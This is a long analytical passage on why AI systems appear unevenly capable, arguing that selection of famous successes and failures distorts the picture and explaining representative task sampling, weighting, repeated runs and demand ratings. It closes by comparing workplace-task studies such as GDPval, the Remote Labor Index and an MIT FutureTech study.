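Training could also make the true profile more uneven. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers, may increase jaggedness by concentrating on specific goals. If developers train models hardest on the tasks in their launch tables, showcase selection would leave the average tasks further behind as well as hiding them. Fixing published failures would have the opposite effect, by improving weak areas. Morris and colleagues give no measurements of either effect, and the balance could differ between developers.

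### Whether the unevenness is real

These selection mechanisms may produce most of the unevenness that people see. Bowman argues that anyone can build a test on which an imperfect model scores zero. If developers advertise the tests that a model passes and critics collect the questions that it fails, the model will look uneven to the public no matter how even its abilities are.

Luck alone can make a model appear to have weak spots. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly. If someone asks it 1,000 questions once each and sorts them by the result, there will be about 900 on which it scored 100% and 100 on which it scored 0%. If they asked the questions again, the model would score about 90% on both groups.

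Famous failures often persist when models are retested. In Opper's test, 33 of 53 models got the car wash question wrong in all ten runs. The models used to filter Humanity's Last Exam scored no more than 8% when they took it again. Some successes repeat just as reliably. GPT-6 Astra settled two of Epoch AI's open conjectures on every attempt. So some of the extreme strengths and weaknesses are real, but selection has exaggerated how common they are.

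Other evidence comes from questions that nobody chose by looking at a model's errors. On Dreyfuss and Raux's school mathematics problems, ChatGPT, unlike people, did about equally well at every level of difficulty. Its profile was flatter than the human one, which makes it jagged by the DeepMind definition. This result concerns a 2023 model and one school subject, but selection can't easily explain it.

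Many writers think that the unevenness will last. Mollick argues in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, written when GPT-5.2 was new, that better models change the shape of the frontier but leave it jagged, and gives memory as a weakness that had barely improved. Toner offers several reasons to expect this:

- Developers can train a model intensively on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, but it is hard to define a good result for business strategy or for planning a child's summer.
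- A programmer can paste a code base into a model's input. A colleague of Toner's who manages a research centre's finances relies on outdated documents, awkward websites and knowing whom to call.
- Scientists using AI want it to work, while soldiers and online businesses face opponents who want it to fail.
- Physical work lags behind mental work, and even jobs that people could do by video call may depend on years of hands-on experience.

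These reasons describe lasting differences between tasks, so they don't depend on which failures are famous. They also predict where AI should be weak, so researchers can test them on tasks that nobody chose for their results. Toner adds that continued jaggedness is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things, and with great disruption before then.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Doubling the number of supports on the bridge shortens the spans from 2 and 8 metres to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still over the longer ones. Greater scale likewise improves performance without changing its relative unevenness. This result assumes that new knowledge arrives without regard to where the gaps are. A developer who put a single new support in the middle of the 8-metre span would leave spans of 2,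 4 and 4 metres, which is much more even. The conclusion is therefore less secure where developers know about a weakness and can train against it.

Morris and colleagues also expect jaggedness to last, and describe it as a structural property of current designs and scaling methods. Part of their evidence is that abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow. They acknowledge that other researchers attribute this to how the tests are scored, so scoring may cause some of the unevenness even without any selection of tasks.

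Another group accepts that today's unevenness is real but expects it to disappear. Morris and colleagues mention the possibility that a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning and fix its remaining weaknesses. Toner describes people who expect the same once AI can automate AI research, because it could then work on whatever it was still bad at. She doesn't think they are obviously wrong, but she wants more attention to the order in which abilities arrive, since weaknesses that eventually disappear may still determine what happens for years beforehand.

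### What follows for arguments about general intelligence

Arguments from a system's best or worst result have a common weakness, because both extremes grow as people test more tasks. If performance follows a bell curve and a tester tries tasks at random, the best and worst results will on average be this far from the system's own mean:

| Tasks tried | Best and worst results, in standard deviations |
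|---|---|
| 10 | ±1.5 |
| 100 | ±2.5 |
| 1,000 | ±3.2 |
| 10,000 | ±3.9 |

The gap between the best and worst known results more than doubles when the number of tasks tried rises from 10 to 10,000, even if the system stays the same. Millions of people now try AI on new tasks every day, so they would keep finding more astonishing successes and more absurd failures even if development stopped.

This creates a problem for definitions of general intelligence that depend on a minimum. Morris and colleagues measure a system's generality by the floor of its abilities, and suggest that a rising floor could give early warning of dangerous new abilities. If testers define the floor as the worst result anyone has found, it will sink as they search harder. If they measure it on tests that builders keep updating with new failures, it may never rise, so the warning may never come. A fixed list of broad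 abilities, each tested on typical tasks, would avoid this, although people would still disagree about what belongs on the list.

Some arguments against humanlike intelligence in AI rely more on the kind of mistakes systems make than on how often they make them. In The Yale Review, Mitchell infers from bizarre and inconsistent errors that whatever internal models these systems have are unlike ours. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that the systems "generalize dramatically worse than people". A few reproducible examples can support Mitchell's inference even if critics searched hard for them. But her inference also depends on people not making the same mistakes, and more than a quarter of the people in Opper's survey also chose to walk to the car wash. Sutskever's claim is about how much worse the systems generalize, so testing it requires results from tasks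 that nobody chose because models fail them.

Arguments from high scores need the same caution. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) finds that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI tests don't necessarily do better on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena). It concludes that scores on intelligence tests are poor predictors of general competence. The disagreement shows that neither ranking can replace the other, but it is weaker evidence about general ability, because ARC-AGI favours tasks that are hard for machines, and companies have entered many private versions of their models in the Arena and published the best.

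Claims about how AI will affect work depend even more on how common its weaknesses are. Mollick argues that a system is only as useful as its worst component, so a small weakness can prevent it from automating a whole job. Morris and colleagues suggest that very jagged systems are more likely to assist workers than to replace them. Suppose a job consists of 20 kinds of task, each with the same independent chance of being a weak spot. If 2% of all tasks are weak spots, the job has a 67% chance of containing none. If 10% are, the chance is only 12%. The same collection of viral failures could appear at either rate, so such claims need an estimate of how common weak spots are, based on tasks chosen without regard to the system's performance.

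## How representative task sampling works

A claim that an AI system can do most office work, or that it can't be trusted with simple questions, is about a population of tasks. Famous successes and failures can't test such a claim, because people picked them for their results. Representative task sampling instead draws tasks from a stated population, using a rule that doesn't depend on how any model performs on them. The idea comes from psychology, where Egon Brunswik argued in the 1940s that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people.

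### Brunswik's representative design

Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, argued that psychologists tested enough people to generalise to others, but gave little thought to whether the objects those people judged were typical. In one study of whether people can judge intelligence from appearance, 274 judges assessed only 12 children. In another case, reported by a newspaper, a crowd tried to tell which of two people on a stage was a railway president and which was a criminal. A bigger crowd would have given a more precise result for those two people, but no better idea of whether appearance reveals intelligence in general. Brunswik suspected that sampling situations might matter more than sampling people, since people probably differ less from one another than situations do.

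Brunswik called his alternative "representative design" and tested it on how well people judge the sizes of objects at different distances. An experimenter stopped a student at random moments in her daily routine, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. He analysed 93 of the 174 situations, those in which the length she judged ran at right angles to her line of sight. Her estimates correlated at about 0.99 with the true sizes. This is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because the largest object was about 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and over such a range an occasional threefold error hardly lowers the correlation. But the result applied to her ordinary surroundings, which an experiment with objects arranged in a laboratory could not have shown.

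Wells and Windschitl point out in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that poor sampling can also leave it unclear what a study has measured. If a study compares trust in doctors and lawyers by showing people one doctor and one lawyer, any difference may come from those two individuals rather than their professions. A test of "planning" that consists of a single puzzle has the same weakness.

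There is good evidence that sampling can change a study's conclusion. Psychologists had long found that people are overconfident about general knowledge, such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more inhabitants. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes a 1991 experiment that compared questions selected by researchers with questions about random pairs of German cities. On the selected questions, people averaged 66.7% confidence but were right 52.9% of the time. On the random pairs, they averaged 70.8% confidence and were right 71.7% of the time, so the overconfidence disappeared.

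The selected questions were also harder, which could explain the difference in that experiment. But a later review of 130 data sets found the same pattern even after allowing for difficulty. Hoffrage helped run the 1991 experiment and so had a stake in the idea, though other researchers conducted the review. Selected questions can therefore make people look overconfident, much as adversarial filtering does with language models.

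### How AI benchmarks choose their tasks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling (taking whatever data is readily available). A further 27.0% used it in part, although elsewhere the paper gives 27.0% as the total for full and partial use combined. Most of the rest picked items to cover a set of topics or to meet a fixed rule. Only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

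These figures depend on how experts read each paper, and two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately well. Even so, the shortage of random sampling is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain.

Convenience sampling can distort a score even if nobody wants to flatter or embarrass a model. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, the American mathematics contest. Entrants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A score on AIME therefore doesn't predict how well the model will do when the numbers are large.

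### The steps

Suppose an insurance company wants to know how well several models would answer its customers' written questions. A representative test would take six steps:

1. **Name the task population.** The company chooses all written questions that customers sent in 2025, and decides in advance what counts as a correct answer.
2. **List the tasks.** It takes the questions from its message archive. Telephone calls aren't in the archive, so the results won't apply to them.
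3. **Draw tasks at random.** It does this before any model has tried them. It can also sort the questions into groups first and draw extra tasks from a small but important group.
4. **Weight the results.** If one group makes up a larger share of the test than of the archive, its results count for less.
5. **Run every model under the same conditions.** These include the harness, the number of attempts and the spending limit.
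6. **Report every result with its margin of error.** Refusals, crashes and unfinished answers stay in the total.

The list of tasks to sample from needs particular care when it comes from records of AI use, because people stop asking a chatbot for things it does badly. Even a random sample of its conversations will therefore contain too few of those tasks.

Checking the answer key can also reintroduce selection bias. If auditors examine only the tasks that models failed and delete the faulty ones, they will leave in any faulty tasks that models passed, and scores will be too high. They should check either every task or a random sample, from which they can estimate how many of the rest are faulty.

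A representative test can be small. With 400 randomly drawn tasks, a success rate has a margin of error of at most about five percentage points, whether the archive holds 20,000 tasks or 20 million. Telling two similar models apart may take many more tasks.

### Correcting a test that has too many hard tasks

A test can have the wrong mix of tasks and still give the right answer after weighting. Suppose 80% of a population is routine and 20% is hard, and a model solves 90% of the routine tasks and 40% of the hard ones. Its true success rate is

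0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Now suppose a tester draws tasks at random within each group but takes far more of the hard ones:

| Group | Share of the population | Tasks in the test | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 10 | 9 |
| Hard | 20% | 90 | 36 |

The model solves 45 of the 100 tasks, so its raw score is 45%. To correct this score, the tester multiplies the success rate in each group by that group's share of the population and adds the results. This is the same calculation as before, and it gives 80%.

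The correction makes the estimate less precise. Ten routine tasks now carry 80% of the weight, so one more failure among them would lower the estimate by eight points. The margin of error is roughly 15 points either way, compared with about 7 for a test of 80 routine tasks and 20 hard ones.

### Why weighting can't undo adversarial filtering

Another builder could produce a test with the same mix by filtering. The builder starts with 100 routine tasks and 150 hard ones. The model solves 90 of the routine tasks and 60 of the hard ones, and the builder removes every task it solved. That leaves 10 routine tasks and 90 hard ones, exactly as in the table, but the model has failed every one. If it gives the same answers again, it will score 0% in both groups, so any weighted average of the two scores will be 0%, not 80%.

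If the builder filters only the hard tasks, the model will score 90% on the routine group and 0% on the hard group. The weighted score is then 72%, which looks plausible but is eight points too low.

Weights correct for how many tasks come from each group but not for which tasks were chosen, so they work only if selection within each group was unrelated to the model's results.

Benchmark builders could keep their difficult tests and still let others estimate ordinary performance if they published the tasks they removed. Adding the 60 hard tasks that the filter model solved back to the 90 it failed restores its 40% success rate. A different model may fail some of the removed tasks, so it would have to attempt them too, but a random sample of them would be enough for a good estimate.

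### Measuring unevenness with repeated runs

Representative tasks give a fair estimate of a system's average performance, but measuring how much its performance varies from task to task requires running each task more than once. Imagine one system with a 50% chance of solving each task, and another that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. If each task is run only once, both systems will solve about half of them, and the results won't distinguish the two.

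A second run reveals the difference. The table adds a third system, with an 80% chance on half of the tasks and a 20% chance on the others:

| Chance of success | Solved both times | Solved once | Never solved | True spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 points |
| 80% on half, 20% on half | 34% | 32% | 34% | 30 points |
| 100% on half, 0% on half | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50 points |

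The last column is the standard deviation of the system's chance of success across tasks. A tester can estimate it from the two runs with the formula

spread = √(B − A²)

where *B* is the share of tasks solved both times and *A* is the average success rate. For the system in the middle row, this is √(0.34 − 0.25), or 0.30. The runs must be independent, so the system can't remember its earlier answer, and the estimate is rough unless there are many tasks.

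Running the same tasks more times is no substitute for sampling more tasks. Suppose one system has a 50% chance of solving each task on every run, while another always solves the same half of the task population and fails the rest. If each system attempts 100 randomly sampled tasks once, its average score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Running each task ten times reduces the margin to about three points for the first system. The second system's margin stays at about ten points because repeating the same tasks adds no information about how it would do on the rest of the population.

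Luck can make a system look weak in a whole category as well as on a single question. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of solving any task and a tester gives it 20 tasks in each of ten categories. It will typically score around 95% in its best category and around 65% in its worst.

Measuring jaggedness as Morris and colleagues define it requires more than a correct measure of spread. A representative sample of people would also have to attempt the same tasks.

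### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Researchers can also try to separate a system's abilities from the mix of tasks in a test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand a task can make. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings on a sample of questions agreed well with those of five people.

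To measure one ability, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand is higher, and calculate the model's success rate at each level. They then fit an S-shaped curve for the chance of success, *p*, using the same function *σ* as item response theory:

p = σ(k(a − d))

Here *d* is the level of demand and *k* is how steeply the chance of success falls as demand rises. The model's ability *a* is the level of demand at which that chance is 50%.

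Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the questions on natural science correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If a tester added 500 copies of each question at the highest level, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

The ratings can also explain why a model does well on one test and badly on another with a similar purpose. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in the version published in *Nature*, describe a small DeepSeek model that scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard section of OlymMATH, another mathematics test. A typical GSM8K question requires quantitative reasoning at level 2 and logical reasoning at level 1. The OlymMATH questions require about level 4 in both, and sometimes 5. The model's abilities, 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning, imply better than even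 odds at level 4 only when a question's other demands are lower. A question that combines several high demands can be much harder.

Demand ratings correct for selection on difficulty if the scales capture what makes the tasks hard and the tester chose tasks at each level without looking at the results. They can't correct for selection on a model's failures. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 questions rated at level 3, and a filter keeps the 20 it failed. The questions are still rated at level 3, but the model's success rate at that level falls from 80% to 0%, which lowers its estimated ability. Wrong answer keys cause a similar error, because they don't change a question's demands. Zhou and colleagues compare their added hard questions to adversarial testing, which is fair if testers write harder questions but not if they collect a model's mistakes.

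The ratings could still help to detect filtering. If a model solves 80% of level-3 questions in a random sample but only 20% of those in a benchmark, something other than the rated demands must be making the benchmark harder. It might be a filter, faulty answer keys or a kind of difficulty that the scales don't cover.

### Applying demand ratings to jobs

An ability profile doesn't show how often a system will succeed at a job unless someone also rates a representative sample of the job's tasks. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, say that rating such a sample would be the most direct solution, but that suitable collections of tasks don't exist for most jobs. They instead asked 410 employees in six fields, from warehousing to programming, to pick the five most important activities in their job and,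 for each activity, to divide 100 points among the five abilities it needed most.

The researchers combined these weights with the abilities of six AI systems, which they had estimated from 19,535 rated questions. The resulting score is useful for comparing systems, but Prunty and colleagues make clear that it isn't a probability of success. It is a weighted geometric mean, so if two abilities matter equally, a system with levels of 1 and 16 gets √(1 × 16) = 4, the same as a system with 4 in both. If the work needs at least 3 in each, only the second system can do it. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to try in a pilot.

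Their questions also rarely demanded high levels of ability. They had combined the abilities into eight broader ones, and no question reached level 5 on any of these. For language, 97% of the questions were at levels 1 and 2. Such a test can't find the point where a very capable system starts to fail, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help.

### Objections to representative sampling

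Many critics have doubted that a natural population of tasks exists. Brunswik conceded that he had never precisely defined the population of situations in his size experiment, and the student's attention had partly determined it. "Everything people do with their minds" is even vaguer. But a benchmark without a stated population has the same problem, less visibly, because readers will still apply its score to some set of tasks. Testers who want to make a broad claim can report results for several reasonable populations and check whether the conclusion changes.

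Any weighting also reflects a judgement about what matters. Testers could weight tasks by how often they occur, how long they take, what they are worth or how much harm a mistake would do. In the earlier example, the model's success rate is 80% if routine tasks get 80% of the weight, but 65% if the two groups count equally. Leaving out weights doesn't avoid this judgement, because each group then counts in proportion to its number of tasks. It is best to publish the result for each group, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

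A random sample will usually miss rare disasters. According to Dhami and colleagues, the psychologist Mats Björkman proposed in 1969 that samples be deliberately biased towards what is important for people's adaptation to the real world. Testers can do this and still report a fair average. If 1% of an insurer's questions concern medical emergencies, it can draw 500 of those along with 500 others, report the emergencies separately, and give them 1% of the weight in the overall score. Prunty and colleagues made a similar compromise when choosing questions, giving 70% of the weight to the mix of demands they found in existing benchmarks and 30% to an even spread over all levels, so that rare, demanding questions would be included. Neither method will find a danger that nobody has thought to list, so failure hunting is still necessary.

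Representative sampling is also slow and expensive. Brunswik called it a "formidable task", and even his followers seldom managed it. Dhami and colleagues examined 74 studies by researchers working in his tradition and found only 12 that reported drawing real cases at random. AI testers have some advantages over psychologists, because a model can attempt thousands of tasks in a day and many tasks already exist as digital records. Privacy concerns and the cost of having experts mark the answers are harder to avoid.

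Lists of human jobs leave out work that only machines do. No employee reads a million documents overnight, so a survey of occupations won't include that task, although an AI system might do it well or cause serious harm with it. Morris and colleagues warn that a list of human mental abilities can miss skills that people lack. Their index also has trouble with tasks that no human can do, because it divides by the spread in human performance and there is none, and clipping the index to keep it finite hides how far ahead the machine is.

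Records of AI use would include some of this work, but Morris and colleagues note that these records always lag behind what systems can do. Testers could add a separate group of machine-only tasks and report success rates for it without a human comparison. Nobody can yet list those tasks as fully as the tasks in an existing job, so the success rates would describe little beyond the listed tasks.

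## What studies with sampled tasks have found

Three recent studies take their tasks from catalogues or samples of paid work, instead of looking for tasks that AI does especially well or badly. None uses a true random sample, but they give a much better idea of ordinary performance than launch announcements or viral mistakes do.

### Where the tasks came from

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to test AI on the kinds of work that contribute most to the American economy. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within these sectors, they chose the 44 occupations with the largest total wages among those done mainly on a computer, including lawyers, nurses and software developers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each. The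 main scores come from a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. The set leaves out physical work and tasks that require proprietary software, confidential personal data or conversations with other people.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers freelance projects, such as animating a product demonstration for a pair of earbuds or drawing up furniture layouts for an apartment. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also organised Humanity's Last Exam, started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They collected 550 past projects from 358 freelancers, added a few from other sources, and kept 240 after review. They excluded projects that required a team, contact with the client or physical labour, and projects whose output evaluators couldn't view in a web browser.

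*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, has the broadest list of tasks. It began with 18,786 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. The researchers used GPT-4 to estimate which of these a language model could speed up by at least 10%, and 62.6% qualified. They then used GPT-5 to turn each task into short scenarios of about 150 words containing all the necessary information. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks.

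| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | MIT FutureTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | 44 mostly digital occupations | Freelance projects in 23 categories | Text tasks in 22 job families |
| Tasks scored | 220 | 240 | 6,648 |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours | 2.75 hours |
| Judges | Experts in the occupation | Three trained evaluators | Workers with experience of the occupation |
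| What counts as a success | At least as good as the professional's version | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's version | A manager would accept it without edits |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% | Not applicable |
| Later result | About 74% | 15.8% | 60%, averaged over 41 models |

### How the judges scored the work

GDPval's experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed about 71% of the time. Style sometimes revealed which work was the model's, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. When GDPval launched, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In a later update, the best model reached roughly 74%. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra would probably do better.

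On the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators judged each project from a reasonable client's point of view, and the majority decided. Their 94.4% agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the projects at random would agree 94% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked the judgements, reviewing every AI success but only 50 of the comparisons for wrongly rejected work. They found no wrong rejections in those 50, which puts the rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. This is good evidence that most of the rejected work was inadequate, but even a few wrong rejections matter when the best score is 2.5%. At a rate of 5.8%, the true best score would have been about 8%.

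The score has since risen well above 2.5%. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completes 15.8% of the projects, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which dates this update to July, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both report 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. The new models also had a better harness than earlier ones, which may explain part of the rise.

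In the MIT study, workers with at least six months' experience in an occupation rated answers from five models on a scale from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work as it was. Answers reached that score 60% of the time. This average includes small models and models from as early as 2023, so it understates what the best ones could do. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the leading models' pass rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

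### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

The two benchmarks give very different results even for the same model. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

Task length probably explains only a small part of the difference in scores. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has found that success falls steeply as tasks get longer. If GPT-5's success fell at the rate in METR's data, going from a 5-hour task to an 11.5-hour one would lower its score from 39% to about 30%. The 5-hour figure is uncertain, because *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of only 2.34 hours for the same 220 GDPval tasks. Starting from 2.34 hours, the score would still fall only to about 23%.

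The kind of product matters more. A typical GDPval task calls for one file, often a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The Remote Labor Index has many projects in video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development and architecture, and a project may require several files that match. One agent produced a house whose appearance changed from one picture to the next, and another made a video lasting eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The agents did much better at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

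A model also has more chances to fail when a project has many necessary parts, as it does when Tower of Hanoi has more disks. A model that gets each of ten independent parts right 83% of the time will complete 16% of projects. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for the usable parts of a project if a necessary part is unusable. Its evaluators could stop and fail a project as soon as they found a critical flaw.

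GDPval instead requires a model to produce work that an expert likes at least as much as the professional's version. This can be easier than satisfying a client if the professional's version has faults, but it can also be harder. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review tasks GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated about half of its work as acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If those ratings are typical of its losses, GPT-5 produced unusable work on fewer than one in five GDPval tasks, although its win rate was only 39%.

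Screening widened the gap further. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of the projects, so including them would provide little information. This is a mild form of adversarial filtering, applied to whole categories rather than individual projects. If writing made up 10% of freelance work and Fable 5 could complete 80% of it, including it would raise the model's score from 15.8% to about 22%. GDPval, by contrast, kept the reports and other documents that make up much of office work.

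### Which way each sample leans

The Remote Labor Index probably underestimates how much freelance work AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded writing and recruited freelancers by category, so a rare kind of work could get as much space as a common one. They show that their mix of projects resembles the mix of Upwork's categories, but acknowledge that jobs on the site are more skewed towards software. Freelancers also chose which past projects to sell and may have picked work they were proud of, which would hold the models to a higher standard.

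On the other hand, excluding teamwork and client contact probably raises the score, since a real client may explain a request badly and change it halfway through. The sample also matches the length of real freelance jobs better than most benchmarks do. Its average project took 28.9 hours, close to the average for 275 jobs completed by randomly selected Upwork freelancers.

GDPval, by contrast, probably overstates what models can do, because its tasks come with all the relevant files and clear instructions, while an employee often has to work out what to do and find the information. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse. However, experts judged that 89% of the tasks were specified about as clearly as real ones, so this bias may be modest for the tasks that are included. The larger uncertainty is about the work GDPval leaves out,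 such as negotiating, supervising and talking to patients. The professionals also wrote tasks for the benchmark instead of submitting a random selection from their past year, and reviewers could reject tasks that looked too simple.

The MIT study has the clearest upward bias. GPT-4 removed the tasks on which it expected language models to save little time, and GPT-5 wrote scenarios that a model could complete using only text. The 69% success rate in installation, maintenance and repair therefore applies only to written work, such as planning a repair, and not to physical repairs. Participants also chose their task from a list for their occupation, which could have favoured familiar tasks. The models had to keep their answers under 700 words, which may have lowered their scores on some longer tasks, although 84% of answers were under 600 words.

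In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index should go along with real usefulness. But they caution that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole digital job, because the tasks are too self-contained. This caution applies at least as strongly to the MIT scenarios, each of which fits into a single paragraph.

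### Whether success falls gradually with task length

Mertens and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could advance through the labour market. In a "crashing wave", models nearly always succeed on tasks up to a certain length and nearly always fail on longer ones, so a small improvement lets them do many new tasks at once. In a "rising tide", the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and new models improve by a similar amount on short and long tasks.

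They estimate the chance of success, *p*, from the time *T*, in minutes, that a task takes a person:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T

Every tenfold increase in length lowers *p* by about 6.6 percentage points. The same kind of curve fitted to METR's data has a slope of −1.08, which is four times as steep. The table shows what the two slopes imply if both curves have the same success rate at one hour.

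| Time for a person | MIT slope | METR slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

The difference could come from errors in the MIT participants' time estimates, which would make their curve look flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. The two medians for GDPval differ by a factor of about two, so some error is likely, but a factor of 5.5 would be extreme. The difference doesn't seem to come from METR's shortest tasks, because leaving them out barely changed METR's slope.

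A better explanation is that the studies tested different work. METR used research and programming tasks, in which one undetected mistake can ruin the result, while a long memo may still be acceptable with a weak paragraph. The slope also varied within the MIT study. It was −0.29 for computing and mathematics, but about half of the job families showed no clear decline. GDPval's results also fit a gradual decline, with win rates highest on tasks under two hours and falling steadily on longer ones.

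When success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, measuring progress by task length can make it sound faster than it is. Mertens and colleagues find that the length of task leading models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, or grows about 22-fold in a year. Because length matters so little in their data, this corresponds to a gain in success rate of only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, so they prefer to report the percentage points.

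They also infer that AI is less likely to take individual workers by surprise, which doesn't follow from the flat curve alone. Suppose that each year AI goes from always failing to always succeeding on a tenth of tasks, spread evenly over all lengths. The average success rate would rise smoothly by ten percentage points a year, yet anyone who specialised in one of those tasks would see it automated suddenly. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same tasks through several generations of models, with repeated attempts at each.

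### How much success varies between kinds of work

In the MIT ratings, more than 60% of answers fell between the best and the worst, so a reader who saw only the famous successes and failures would miss them. At most about 10% of answers scored 3 or below, which meant they needed substantial or complete rework. Roughly 30% were useful after editing, 33% were acceptable as they were, and 27% were better than an average worker's.

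Success rates also differ little between broad fields compared with the contrast between an AI disproving a conjecture and an AI advising people to eat rocks. They ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The standard deviation across the 22 job families is about 5.5 percentage points, and some of that is chance. Only 600 ratings cover legal work, and they are not fully independent because each worker rated five answers to the same scenario. If those five ratings had always agreed, chance would account for roughly a third of the variance between families, and the real standard deviation would be between 4 and 5 points. Lawyers may also have rated answers more strictly than mechanics did.

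These averages can't show whether AI is equally reliable on every task. Participants rated only one answer from each model per scenario, so the study can't distinguish a model that always fails the same 40% of tasks from one that has a 60% chance of succeeding on each task.

GDPval found more variation between occupations. In some, every model had a low win rate, while in government, retail and wholesale trade the strongest models came close to parity with professionals. Because GDPval compares models with people on the same tasks, these differences are closer to jaggedness in the DeepMind sense than the MIT success rates are. But GDPval has only one professional's work for each task, so the results don't show how much people vary.

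GDPval has five public tasks per occupation, so chance could also produce large differences between occupations. A model that would always win half of all possible tasks in every occupation and always lose the other half would still be expected to win all five tasks in one or two of the 44 occupations and lose all five in another one or two. If every model does badly in an occupation, its five tasks may just be unusually hard, or the professional the models were compared with may be unusually good.

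Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt every task three times and had each attempt graded three times. The repeated attempts could help separate a model's consistent weaknesses from bad luck, but the paper's results by sector and occupation are plain win rates, which don't separate the two. *Joules-to-GDP* adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, with only two or three tasks for each.

The Remote Labor Index shows the sharpest contrasts between types of work. Agents had some successes in audio and images but very few in projects that required them to inspect and correct a complicated visual product. At launch, however, the best agent completed only six projects, too few to estimate a success rate for each of the 23 categories. Even Fable 5's 38 successes average fewer than two per category, and Fable 5's overall score has a margin of error of about five points either way.

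The all-or-nothing scoring also hides differences among the failures. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the products, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%, and some products had more than one of these problems. A video with one bad scene and an empty file both count as failures, though a client might be able to use the video after an hour of editing. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare the models' products with each other. These comparisons showed steady progress among models that all scored below 3% on complete projects.

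### How well benchmarks match people's jobs

Most tests of AI agents cover a much narrower range of work than these studies. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match examples from 43 benchmarks to the occupations and work activities in O\*NET. Two human annotators checked a sample of 90, and the model's matches agreed with their judgments about 90% of the time.

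The benchmarks concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American employment. Other fields are underrepresented even though much of their work is digital:

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
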